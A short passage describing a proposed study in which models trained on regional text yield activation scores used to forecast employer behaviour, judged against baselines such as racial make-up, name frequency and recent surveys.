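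Researchers could train a separate model on local text from each of many regions, record the activation scores and publish their forecasts before anyone collected the data on employers. To show that the scores measured local attitudes, they would need forecasts more accurate than ones based on the region's racial make-up, the frequency of the names and the most recent survey.
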